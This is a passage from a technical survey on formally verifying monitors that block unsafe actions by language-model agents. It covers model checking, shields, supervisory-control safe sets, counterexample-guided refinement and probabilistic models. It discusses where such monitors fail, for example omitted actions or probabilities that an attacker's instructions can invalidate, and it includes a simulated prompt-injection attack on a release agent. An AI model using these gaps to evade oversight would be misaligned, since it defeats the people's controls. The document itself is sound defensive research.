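*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a policy-enforcement design that illustrates both halves of this rule. The design compiles a policy into a grammar of permitted actions. As the language model writes an action, the enforcement software sets the probability of every continuation outside the grammar to zero. In Sharma's hospital example, the maximum dose of the cancer drug vincristine falls from 1.5 to 0.75 mg/m². The agent then can't issue a higher dose, so a model of the system can leave higher doses out. But a dose within the limit may harm a patient by interacting with another drug. Sharma acknowledges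 that the grammar doesn't exclude such a dose, and that the system would execute the action and record it as compliant.

### What a check of 324 states supports

Sharma described the enforcement logic in TLA+ and checked it with TLC, the language's model checker. TLC generated 1,738 states, of which 324 were distinct, to a depth of 8, and found no violation. The model has one agent, three actions (a safe dosage, an unsafe dosage and a referral to a human), at most five policy versions, and a network that is either connected or cut.

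Sharma's check most likely covers runs of any length within this small model, because the depth of 8 is probably not a cut-off. According to the *TLC Options Page*, TLC normally explores every reachable state, and its depth-limited mode can't use several workers in parallel. Sharma used ten workers. The main limits on the check are the numbers of agents, actions and policy versions.

The result supports the claim that, under the modeled enforcement logic, an action that violates the current policy can only have the status "deny" in any reachable state. Sharma notes that the model omits concurrent agents, realistic conflicts between policy updates and unlimited sequences of policy versions. The model also assumes which dosage is safe, so the result does not show whether the policy protects patients.

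To extend the result to larger systems, Sharma appeals to the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most design errors already show up in small models. The hypothesis is a good reason to run such checks, but it doesn't rule out an error that takes two agents to produce. Sharma leaves a proof without these limits to future work.

TLC stores a short fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself, so it may overlook a state whose fingerprint matches another's. The paper also reports a "collision probability" of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is the probability of such a match, not of harm.

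A check can find no violations because the model is missing an action. The *Model Checking Results Page*, part of the documentation for TLC, warns that designers often write models in which an action isn't available when it should be. The model then can't reach some states that the real system can, and this never causes a safety violation. TLC therefore reports how often it used each action, and an action that was never used usually indicates a mistake. But TLC can't report a count for an action that the designer left out of the model entirely, such as a clean-up job.

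Some designers test whether their check can fail. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an agent model with 273 reachable states and five safety properties. The checker also ran on five deliberately broken versions and caught each one. This is good evidence that the properties aren't trivially true, but it covers only faults the designers thought of.

In *Pramana* (2026), which concerns verifying the claims that agents make to one another, TLC explored all 38,563 distinct states across three small models and found no violation. Its search of a larger model, with three claims, two agents and two verifiers, reached more than 166 million states before the computing budget ran out. The larger search supports a weaker conclusion about its own model, because a violation could lie among the states it never reached.

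### Pruning for planning and pruning for safety

Researchers in automated planning also remove irrelevant parts of world models, but usually to find plans faster. *Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) starts from the goal and adds the facts that actions need in order to reach it. It can leave out a needed fact if that fact is true at the start and none of the remaining actions can change it. In one Minecraft task, pruning cut a space of about 10¹³⁵ states by more than 100 orders of magnitude, and planning time fell from over 57 minutes to just over 3.5 minutes.

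They prove that every plan in the pruned model works in the original, and that the pruned model keeps an optimal plan if one exists. *Theory and Algorithms for Partial Order Based Reduction in Planning* (2011) has a similar result for dropping redundant orders. Neither result guarantees that the agent avoids a harm the goal doesn't mention.

Kumar and colleagues' example shows how such a harm can disappear from a pruned model. An agent in a playroom has to frighten a toy monkey by throwing a ball at a bell. The agent's hand may knock the thermostat as it moves. Temperature doesn't matter for the goal, so the pruned model has one action for moving the hand and leaves out any effect on temperature. A monitor that had to keep the room below a certain temperature could not use this model.

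Adding the safety condition to the goal would keep the temperature in the pruned model, but the model could still omit facts the plan depends on. The throw works only while music is playing. If the music is on at the start, the pruned model can omit both the music and the button that turns it off, because a planner has no reason to press that button. A language model might press it anyway. A monitor could rely on the pruned model only if it blocked every discarded action that could change an omitted fact, and if no other person or process could change one.

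The savings also depend on how much of the world is provably irrelevant. *MinePlanner* (2023) tried task scoping on larger Minecraft building tasks. Scoping gave no advantage on the easy and medium versions, where the algorithm treated the whole domain as relevant. The hard versions contained many irrelevant objects, but the method could not run on them because it first needs a complete list of concrete actions.

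## Deciding what to block when tool outcomes cannot be controlled

In the clean-up example, the monitor had to refuse every move into the temporary folder because it could not stop the nightly job or the human's next decision. The simulation theorem can confirm that such a monitor is safe once a designer has written its list of permitted actions, but it does not show how to find that list. The designer also wants the monitor to block no more than necessary and let the agent finish its work.

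To compute such a list, the designer has to separate the steps the monitor controls from those it doesn't. The monitor can allow or block each action the agent proposes, but what happens next depends on tools, people and incidents. Researchers treat this as a game in which the monitor must avoid the bad states whatever happens in the steps it doesn't control.

### Safety games and shields

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) defined the problem of computing a component that enforces safety properties on a running system. They expected the method to scale because a complex system tends to have few critical properties, which are fairly easy to specify. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their shield either gives the program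 a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

In each round of their game, the environment picks an observation that the abstract model allows, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if it never reaches a bad state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever observations the environment picks, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in that region.

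One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve could let in 6 litres before it can close again, and there may be no outflow in that time.

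The shield also opens the valve when the level gets too low, because the tank would otherwise run dry. A monitor that can only refuse actions could not protect this tank. Such a monitor can protect a system only if waiting is safe, or if it keeps the agent out of states where waiting is dangerous.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which allowing the action would create some probability of a violation, whatever the program did afterwards. But the action may be harmless in the real environment, so a shield with a coarse model can block many safe actions even when it interferes as little as that model allows.

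The construction also counts the game as won if the environment does something the model rules out. This is sensible because no shield can guard against arbitrary behavior, but it means the guarantee ends as soon as the environment departs from the model.

### Supervisory control and the safe set

Control theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, mainly for factories and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, asked when a supervisor can keep a process within a set of legal event sequences. The supervisor can prevent controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown.

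The answer depends on a condition that Ramadge and Wonham, in their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, call controllability. Let L be the set of all event sequences the process can produce, Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events, and K a set of desired sequences. Write K̄ for K together with every beginning of a sequence in K. Then K is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

In other words, if the sequence so far is acceptable and an uncontrollable event can come next, the longer sequence must be acceptable too.

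Gu and Zhu apply this theory to language agents. The agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are not. On a finite model, the designer can compute the safe set as follows:

1. Start with all states that are not bad.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable outcome can lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
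4. Permit an agent's action only if it leads to a state in the remaining set.

In the clean-up example, with its 48 concrete states, the human's approvals and the nightly job are uncontrollable.

| Pass | States removed | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 | A wrongful deletion has already occurred | 24 |
| 1 | 14 | The folder holds an unapproved file, which the job can delete | 10 |
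| 2 | 4 | The folder holds only the approved file, but the human may approve the other file instead | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | Approvals and the job leave the folder empty | 6 |

In the six remaining states, the temporary folder is empty and no wrongful deletion has occurred. The monitor permits selecting either file, permits a deletion if the selected file is the approved one, and refuses every move. A check that looked only one event ahead would keep the four states removed in the second pass, because harm from those states takes two uncontrollable events.

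The procedure always ends, since the model is finite and every pass except the last removes at least one state. The resulting monitor is safe on the model because neither permitted actions nor uncontrollable outcomes can lead out of the set of remaining states.

It is also maximally permissive, meaning that no safe monitor permits anything more. Under any other safe monitor, none of the states the system can reach is bad. Uncontrollable outcomes from these states lead only to other states in the same set, because the monitor cannot block them. The procedure therefore never removes any of these states, so every action the other monitor permits in them leads to a state in the safe set. If the initial state is not in the safe set, no monitor can make the model safe.

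Computing the table of permitted actions takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of components. The designer computes the table in advance, so the monitor only has to look up the current state when the agent proposes an action.

### Leaving a way to finish

A monitor that refuses everything would be safe too, so the designer also specifies terminal states, in which a run is over. Gu and Zhu count a run as finished if the agent has completed the task, stopped without acting, or handed the task to a human. A monitor is nonblocking if every state the system can reach under it has a path to a terminal state.

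This requires a second kind of removal, which deletes every state from which no path inside the set leads to a terminal state. A remaining state may then have an uncontrollable outcome that leads to a deleted state, so the procedure must repeat the first kind of removal. It alternates between the two until neither changes the set. Gu and Zhu adapt a result of Ramadge and Wonham to show that a safe and nonblocking monitor exists if and only if the initial state remains in the set, and that the monitor computed this way is the most permissive one.

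If two sets meet both requirements, so does their union. This means there is always a largest such set, which gives a single most permissive monitor. Ramadge and Wonham warn that this can fail in extended models, such as those with communication delays. Designers may then have to choose between several monitors, none of which permits everything the others do.

The survey illustrates both requirements with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is for either the cat or the mouse, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The computed supervisor allows only one animal to be out of its starting room at a time. When the cat is out, it may roam the rest of the maze, but when the mouse is out, it may enter only rooms from which it can get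 back.

Nonblocking is a weak guarantee for an agent. It means only that some run to a terminal state exists, and that run may depend on a reviewer who never replies or on the agent proposing the right action. The run may also exist in the model but not in the real system. Gu and Zhu's theorem on transfer to the running system covers only safety.

### What the abstraction must guarantee

When the designer runs this computation on merged states, the real system must be able to reproduce the monitor's choices, and the model must cover the environment's responses. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues introduced alternating simulation for such comparisons in *Alternating Refinement Relations*. They observed that under the usual definitions, a component could pass the comparison by restricting its environment, for example by refusing some of its inputs.

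Their definition corresponds to a game between an antagonist, who tries to break the match between two systems, and a protagonist, who tries to maintain it. Applied to a monitor, each round has four steps:

1. The antagonist picks a choice for the monitor in the abstract model.
2. The protagonist picks a choice for the monitor in the concrete system.
3. The antagonist picks the outcome in the concrete system.
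4. The protagonist must find a matching outcome in the abstract model.

If the protagonist can continue forever, the monitor can enforce in the concrete system whatever it can enforce in the model.

However, the choice in the second step may depend on the full concrete state. Suppose an agent can delete A or B directly, and the model has an action "delete the approved file" that is available whenever something is approved. This action satisfies alternating simulation, because "delete A" matches it if A is approved and "delete B" matches it if B is. But a monitor whose only information is that something is approved can't determine which deletion to permit.

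Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, identified this problem in control engineering, where a controller often receives only a rounded measurement of the state. Their solution is a stricter relation that requires the same action in the model and the system. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives a compact version for an abstraction map α. For every concrete state x and every action u that the model offers in α(x):

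1. The system can execute u in x.
2. If u can take the system from x to x′, then u can take the model from α(x) to α(x′).

Reissig and colleagues prove that under these conditions, any controller computed on the model also works on the system when the controller receives only the abstract state. They also prove the converse, that if every such controller works, the conditions must hold.

The second condition is the step condition of ordinary simulation, limited to the actions that the model offers, but the first is new. If the model offers an action that the system can't execute, the attempt may fail harmlessly, but the failure matters if the monitor's strategy or the agent's way to finish relies on that action. For example, a model might merge states in which the agent's credentials are valid with states in which they have expired, and offer "abort the rollout" in all of them, although the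 system can't execute it with expired credentials.

The second condition must also cover events that nobody on the monitor's side starts, such as incidents, and the model must classify them correctly. If the model treats an uncontrollable event as one the monitor can refuse, the computed monitor may rely on a refusal that is impossible.

### A release agent with no safe way to deploy

Gu and Zhu use an agent that releases software to show how much this classification matters. The agent plans a patch and requests tests and a security scan. If the results are good and a human approves, the agent starts a rollout, which the deployment infrastructure completes. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and the bad states are those in which a release went live during a freeze.

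The paper models the workflow as a Petri net, in which facts such as an approval are tokens that actions consume and produce. For each of five versions of the workflow, it computes the most permissive monitor that is safe and nonblocking.

| Rollout | Can the monitor stop a started rollout from completing? | Recovery steps in the model | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phase | Yes | None | No |
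| One phase | Yes | The agent can abort a rollout caught by a freeze | No |
| One phase | Yes | Abort, and freezes can end | Yes |
| One phase | No | Abort, and freezes can end | No |
| Two phases | No | Abort, and freezes can end | Yes |

In the first two versions, the requirement to leave a way to finish prevents deployment. If a freeze starts before an approval is used, that approval can never be used, because the freeze never ends. Since an incident may follow any approval, the monitor prevents approvals. Once freezes can end, the agent can deploy, but only on the assumption that the monitor can stop a rollout from completing. Gu and Zhu call this assumption optimistic, because once a rollout starts, the infrastructure completes it without further action by the agent.

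Without that assumption, the model has 30 reachable states, two of them bad. The first pass of the safe-set computation removes the state in which a rollout is under way during a freeze, because the rollout may complete. The second pass removes the state in which a rollout is under way and there is no freeze, because an incident may begin. No state with a rollout under way remains, so every safe monitor must block the agent from starting one. The abort step doesn't help because the rollout may complete before the agent aborts it.

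Approvals are then useless again, and the computed monitor blocks them even though they are human decisions. When Gu and Zhu also treat the reviews and the judgments on tests as uncontrollable, only terminal states remain after the computation, so there is no safe monitor that leaves a way to finish.

The fault lies in the deployment process, so a better monitor can't fix it. Gu and Zhu split the rollout into one phase that stages the release and another that publishes it, and the monitor can refuse the second. If a freeze begins while a release is staged, the monitor refuses publication until the freeze ends. With this change, all 30 states that are not bad are safe, even if reviews and judgments are uncontrollable. This depends on publication taking effect as soon as the monitor permits it. If publication took several minutes, an incident could begin in the meantime and the original problem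 would return.

They also simulated an attack in which hidden instructions tell the agent to deploy at once. A script replaced the language model and sometimes proposed legitimate steps too early. Without a monitor, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorized deployment even when there was no attack. A simulated classifier that recognized only injected requests didn't prevent these. The Petri-net monitor allowed no unauthorized deployments, but it refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature steps per run. Its success in blocking unauthorized deployments follows directly from the rule that a rollout consumes an approval, so the simulation is more an illustration of the design than a test of it.

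### Refusals when the agent tries again

In classical supervisory control, a blocked event doesn't happen. A language model may propose a blocked action again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that in this setting the most permissive monitor can cause arbitrarily more refusals than a stricter one.

Their example has a start, a room and a goal. From the start, the agent proposes to enter the room with probability a and to go directly to the goal with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes a harmful action with probability b and the exit to the goal with probability 1 − b. The room itself is safe, so the most permissive monitor lets the agent enter and then refuses the harmful action each time. A stricter monitor refuses entry. The expected numbers of refusals are

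ab/(1 − b) for the most permissive monitor and a/(1 − a) for the stricter one.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, these are 49.5 and 1. As b approaches 1, the first number grows without limit while the second stays at 1. The value of b could be this high if the room contains a document with hidden instructions that keep prompting the agent to take the harmful action.

When the number of calls is limited, the extra refusals cause tasks to fail. With a limit of 20 calls, the agent gets stuck in the room and runs out of calls in about 41% of runs under the most permissive monitor. Under the stricter monitor, it runs out of calls in about one run in a million.

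Gu and Zhu therefore refine the most permissive monitor with an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. The refined monitor also refuses a safe action when permitting it has a higher expected cost than refusing it and waiting for another proposal. In the release example, the tests and the scan can run in either order. If the tests have run but the scan has not, the agent asks to deploy with probability h. The refined monitor makes the scan run first if and only if h is above 43/60, or about 0.72. At h = 0.98, these premature requests add about 24 expected refusals under the most permissive monitor and about 1.2 under the refined one.

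A wrong estimate can make the refined monitor much more obstructive but not unsafe, because the refinement only removes permissions. In the room example, if the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 but the designer estimates 0.5 and 0.99, the refined monitor refuses entry and the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of 2.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's probabilities stay the same after a refusal. A real language model may change its plan, repeat the refused call every time or give up. The exact figures are therefore less useful than the general point that sending an agent to a safe state can be a bad choice.

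The monitor could avoid many refusals by showing the agent which actions it permits, as one version of the shield by Alshiekh and colleagues does. Gu and Zhu assume that the monitor keeps this list hidden. If the list were visible, an attacker who controls the agent's input could learn at once which actions are permitted, instead of having to test them one proposal at a time.

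## Refinement loops: repairing a model that is too coarse

In the file example, even the most permissive safe monitor built on the four-state model blocks every deletion, because the model doesn't record which file has approval. The designer could go back to all 12 concrete states, but a real environment has far too many states to model this way. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement adds detail only where its absence causes a false alarm.

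Five computer scientists introduced the method in 2000 in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. In 2003, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, gave the full account. The procedure is a loop:

1. Build the existential abstraction for the current predicates and check whether it can reach a bad state. If it can't, the system is safe and the loop ends.
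2. Otherwise, take the path to harm that the model checker found, called a counterexample, and replay it on the concrete system.
3. If the system can follow the path to its end, report a real danger and stop.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious. Find the abstract state where the replay got stuck, add a predicate that splits it, and return to step 1.

The replay follows every matching concrete state at once. Let the counterexample be z₁, …, zₙ, and let S₁ be the set of initial concrete states merged in z₁. With post and γ as before, each further set is

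Sᵢ₊₁ = post(Sᵢ) ∩ γ(zᵢ₊₁).

If no set is empty, the danger is real. If Sᵢ₊₁ is the first empty set, the system can reach the states in Sᵢ along this path, but none of them has a step to zᵢ₊₁. The model has a step from zᵢ to zᵢ₊₁ only because zᵢ also contains other concrete states that have one. The new predicate must separate those states from the ones in Sᵢ.

### A tool with a budget of two calls

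Suppose a tool has a budget b of two calls, and a counter c records the calls made so far. Each call requires b to be positive, lowers b by 1 and raises c by 1. The harm is c reaching 3, which can't happen because the budget runs out after two calls.

The designer starts with two predicates, "b is positive" and "c is at least 3". The system starts with b = 2 and c = 0. The model merges this state with the five others in which b is 1 or 2 and c is below 3. One of them is b = 1, c = 2, where a single call gives b = 0, c = 3. So in the model, one call from the start can cause harm.

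The replay starts at b = 2, c = 0, and one call leads to b = 1, c = 1, which is harmless. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and the new predicate must separate b = 2, c = 0 from b = 1, c = 2.

The predicate "b + c = 2" separates the two states, since the sum is 2 in the first and 3 in the second. Every call leaves the sum unchanged, so the refined model can reach only states where the sum is 2. If c were 3, b would have to be −1, which is impossible. The second check therefore finds no path to harm, which completes the proof.

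The predicate "c = 0" would also have separated the two states, but it would have helped much less. After one call, the model would again merge the real state with b = 1, c = 2, so a two-call path to harm would remain. With a budget of 1,000 calls, a loop that added one value of c at a time could need a thousand rounds.

Many tools find predicates by Craig interpolation. They write the impossible path as a contradictory formula and split it into two parts. An interpolant is a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second and uses only variables found in both. Both "b + c = 2" and "c = 0" qualify here, so the number of rounds depends on which one the solver returns. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) points out that a refinement removes the spurious path but may leave others of different lengths.

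Clarke and colleagues also prove that finding the split that adds the fewest abstract states is NP-hard. Their tool therefore uses a fast method that may split more than necessary.

After three refinements, the refinement tool found a previously unnoticed bug in a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two leading model checkers had failed to verify. However, the tool worked on a shortened design, which Fujitsu's engineers had cut by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600. If it had found no bug, the proof would have covered the full processor only if the engineers' cuts were sound.

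### When the loop ends

On a finite system, the loop always ends, because each refinement splits an abstract state and there can never be more abstract states than concrete ones. It ends with either a proof that the system cannot reach harm or a real path to harm.

A counterexample to an "eventually" claim can be an endless loop, as with the merged "retrying" state. The 2000 paper uses the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the model merges green and yellow into "go", the modeled light can stay in "go" forever. To test such a loop, it is enough to replay it n + 1 times, where n is the number of concrete states in the loop's smallest abstract state. "Go" contains two concrete states, so three repetitions are enough. The real light can stay in "go" for two steps but not for three, so the counterexample is spurious.

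For programs with unbounded data, the loop may run forever. *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002) shows that no algorithm can always decide whether some finite set of predicates is enough for a proof. If the loop always takes the shortest counterexample first, it will eventually find any real violation, as *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves for its own class of systems.

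Every model in the sequence is an over-approximation, so a designer who runs out of time can still use the latest one, though the monitor will block more than it has to.

The basic loop rebuilds the whole model after every refinement, which wastes work. Henzinger and colleagues avoid this in BLAST, a tool for checking C programs. When BLAST finds a path to an error, it works backwards from the error to the point where the path becomes impossible. It then adds the new predicate only from that point on.

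The example program must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. The proof needs a predicate comparing the variables `new` and `old` in one branch, and a predicate for whether `got_lock` is zero in the other. BLAST tracks each predicate only where the proof uses it. A model of an agent's workflow could likewise track file approvals only in the part that deletes files.

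CPAchecker, a later tool, also refines its model on demand. *Explicit-Value Analysis Based on CEGAR and Interpolation* (2012) describes a version of the loop that tracks the exact values of chosen variables instead of predicates. When the loop finds a spurious path, it tracks more variables. In the file example, these would hold the identities of the approved file and the selected file.

### Refining a monitor

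The loop described so far checks a system that is already complete. While a designer is still computing the monitor, a path to harm matters only if the monitor can't block it. In *Counterexample-guided Control*, Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2003) therefore use as a counterexample a strategy by which the environment defeats the controller, whatever the controller does.

In *Summary*, a set of seminar notes on that paper, Dahrendorf (2008) explains how the abstraction stays sound. In each abstract state, the controller keeps only the moves it has in every merged concrete state, while the environment gets every move it has in any of them. A controller that wins with these handicaps also wins in the real system.

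A winning strategy for the environment forms a tree, because it needs an answer to each of the controller's choices. The replay works from the ends of the tree back to the root:

- Where the controller chooses, it keeps the concrete states from which every choice leads to harm.
- Where the environment moves, it keeps those from which at least one of its moves in the tree leads to harm.

The counterexample is real if at least one state remains at the root.

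In the file example, this loop would stop immediately if the only requirement were that no wrongful deletion occurs, because a monitor that refuses every deletion meets that requirement. The designer has to add a second requirement, such as never refusing a deletion that a human has approved.

Now, once the human has approved something and the agent proposes a deletion, either choice the coarse monitor makes may break a requirement. As before, each pair lists the approved file first.

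| Monitor's choice | Concrete states in which it breaks a requirement |
|---|---|
| Permit the deletion | (A, B), (B, A) |
| Refuse the deletion | (A, A), (B, B) |

No concrete state appears in both rows, so in every real situation one of the two choices is right, and the counterexample is spurious. Replaying the paths one at a time would have missed this, because each failure can occur in the real system, but the two can't occur from the same state.

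The refinement splits the abstract state into the two groups in the table by adding the predicate "the approval matches the selected file". The monitor can then permit every approved deletion and refuse the rest. The refined model has three states without a wrongful deletion, compared with six in the smallest bisimilar model. Gu and Zhu's approval digests serve the same purpose as the new predicate.

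The loop may also require a predicate that the monitor can't evaluate, such as whether a timed-out request has taken effect. The designer then has to give the monitor a way to check or accept the extra refusals.

*Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) extends the method to games that involve chance, and *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) adapts the loop to probabilistic models.

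### Omitted behavior produces no counterexample

The loop removes false alarms from a sound model. It can't discover behavior that the model omits, because only a path to harm in the model triggers a refinement. In the hand-written model of the file example, every deletion after an approval is harmless, so there is no such path. A loop starting from this model would declare it safe at the first check.

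An incomplete description of the concrete system is even more dangerous, because refinement can then remove protection that the coarse model provided. Suppose the tool's first call times out after taking effect, and the software repeats it without charging the budget again. The system is now in the state b = 1, c = 2, which the replay had ruled out, and the next call causes the harm.

A monitor based on the original two predicates would have blocked every call, including this one. The refined monitor permits calls because the replay used a description that didn't include automatic retries. Designers should therefore be at least as careful about the system used for the replay as about the abstract model.

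### What the replay can run on

The concrete system is the design for a processor and the source code for a C program, but for a language agent it includes tools, remote services and people. A designer has three main substitutes for such a system.

| Replay on | If the replay succeeds | If the replay fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, analyzed for all inputs | The code allows the harm, provided the analysis describes outside services correctly | No run of the code follows this path, under the same condition |
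| A sandbox | The harm can occur in the sandbox, and in the real environment if the sandbox is faithful | The attempts failed, but another starting state, delay or tool result might succeed |
| Recorded runs | The harm has already occurred | The path doesn't appear in these records |

Before adding a predicate, the loop needs proof that a path is impossible, and only an analysis of the source code can provide it. If a designer refines the model because a few attempts to reproduce the path in a sandbox failed, the refined model may leave out a real danger. A sandbox is still a good way to confirm that a danger is real. Recorded runs can suggest where a predicate may be missing, because the same action in the same abstract state will sometimes have led to different results, and statistical tests can look for such cases.

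Henzinger and colleagues see BLAST's ability to work directly on the implementation as an advantage, since a hand-made model may be wrong. Tools for agents are moving in this direction. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentProof, which extracts a workflow graph from code written in any of four agent frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy that requires a human checkpoint. But such analysis covers only workflows with fixed steps, and most deployed agents choose their steps as they go.

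Running such an analysis used to take specialist knowledge. *FM Meets AI* (Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz, 2026) gives coding agents such as Claude Code skills for finding and selecting a suitable verification tool. That could make it easier to check the code of an agent's own tools. It doesn't help with a remote service whose code is secret, or with a human reviewer. For these, the model has to include every response the designer can't rule out.

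### Abstractions written by language models

Choosing predicates takes judgment, and a language model could suggest them. This is fairly safe if other software derives the world model's steps by existential abstraction, because a useless predicate only makes the world model larger. The risk is greater when the language model writes the steps or the specification, since a mistake there can make the monitor miss a path to harm.

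Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o simplify descriptions written in PDDL, a language that defines actions by their preconditions and effects. For example, a simplified description can merge booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb into one action, "book accommodation", and leave out the view from the room. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail like the view, but it made more when it had to merge alternative actions or whole sequences of actions.

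GPT-4o was also better at abstracting actions than at abstracting the facts that go with them. This is a weakness for a monitor, because facts define its abstract states. The researchers checked the results with planning software and human experts, but they didn't formally verify that the abstractions were sound. They also didn't require GPT-4o to state which concrete situations each abstract fact covers. Without that mapping, a designer can't test the conditions for a simulation relation.

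### Specifications written by language models

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Its main evidence is the Planetarium benchmark, which tests whether language models can translate plain-English tasks into PDDL. GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right in 34.2%. A verifier would accept most of the wrong translations as input and could then prove a plan safe under a requirement nobody intended.

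These figures come from old models. Errors fall when the language model asks the user about ambiguous requirements or breaks them into simpler parts, but the survey found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested how well newer models write specifications for 164 small programming problems. A good specification accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. For each problem, a language model tried to prove that the specification accepts the known correct outputs, about 756 on average. The specification failed if that language model could also prove that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28.05% of its specifications passing, compared with 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

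The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the proofs. Experts wrote and cross-checked specifications for the same problems, but the best prover in the study could confirm that these accept all correct outputs in only 30.49% of cases. Gemini's specifications may therefore be much better than 28% suggests. For this reason, the researchers treat a failed proof as inconclusive.

The tests with wrong outputs are also useful for monitors. If a specification omits a harm, the refinement loop doesn't search for it and reports that the system is safe. A designer can look for such gaps by collecting events that are certainly harmful, such as deleting B when the human approved only A, and checking that the specification classifies each one as a bad state.

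## Probabilities computed on merged states

Some harms are impossible to rule out. Gu and Zhu's release agent can never deploy in one phase, because an incident may begin during the rollout. If that happens in only one rollout in a thousand, a designer may accept the risk and require only that the probability of harm be at most p.

This guarantee requires more of the abstract model than a "never" claim, for which it is enough that the model contains every step the system can take. A bound of p also depends on the probabilities of those steps, and merging states can make those probabilities wrong.

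### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a transition system that gives, for each state x and action u, the probability P(x′ | x, u) of each next state x′. It assigns probabilities to tool failures, human decisions and incidents, but not to the controller's choices. The controller may follow any policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that can be random and can depend on the whole run so far.

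The definition includes the Markov assumption: the current state and the action fix the probabilities of what comes next, whatever happened earlier.

Let V(x) be the highest probability of harm that any controller can cause from x, using only the actions the monitor permits there. V is 1 in the bad states, and in every other state

V(x) = maxᵤ Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, u) V(x′).

V is the smallest solution of these equations. If V is at most p in the initial state, the guarantee holds for every controller, so it still applies if the language model changes.

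### When merging keeps probabilities exact

Computer scientists have a probabilistic version of bisimulation, which Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, credit to Larsen and Skou (1991). They define it for systems without a choice of actions. With actions added, two concrete states may merge if they meet three conditions:

1. They agree on every fact the specification mentions.
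2. They have the same actions available.
3. For every action and every abstract state z′, they have the same total probability of moving into z′.

The third condition requires the two states to lead to the same merged groups with the same probabilities, but the concrete states they reach within those groups can differ. The merged model then gives the exact probability of harm.

Bisimilarity requires exactly equal probabilities, and Spork and colleagues point out that even an infinitesimally small change can break it. Suppose two servers each fail during a rollout with probability 0.02. A model can treat them as one. If the second server's failure probability is really 0.0201, the servers are no longer bisimilar and the model has to keep them separate.

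### A probability that describes the old controller

In the file example, the abstract state "something approved, no wrongful deletion" badly fails the third condition because it merges states where a deletion is harmless with states where it is wrongful.

Suppose a designer estimates a single probability from logs. Ten of the agent's 100 deletions in this abstract state removed the wrong file, so the designer enters 0.10 in the model. With a threshold of p = 0.15 and one deletion per run, the monitor permits the deletion. If a new controller or an attacker's instructions then always select the wrong file first, the actual probability of harm becomes 1.

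Nothing in the environment has changed. The 0.10 measured only how often the old controller had selected the wrong file.

Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. The measured probability of moving from a merged state z to z′ under u approaches

Σₓ w(x) P(z′ | x, u),

where the sum runs over the concrete states x merged in z, P(z′ | x, u) is the total probability of moving from x into z′, and w(x) is the share of the logged uses of u that took place in x. In the file example this is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1. More data from the same controller makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still depends on that controller's weights.

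The Markov assumption fails on the merged states too, because the result of a deletion depends on earlier approvals and selections that the abstract state doesn't record. Starre and colleagues construct a small example in which the past has a smaller effect. A process leaves a merged state for either X or Y and then returns. After returning from X, it goes to X again with probability 0.6, but after returning from Y, it goes to X with probability 0.4, so no single probability of going to X is correct in both cases.

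### Intervals and games

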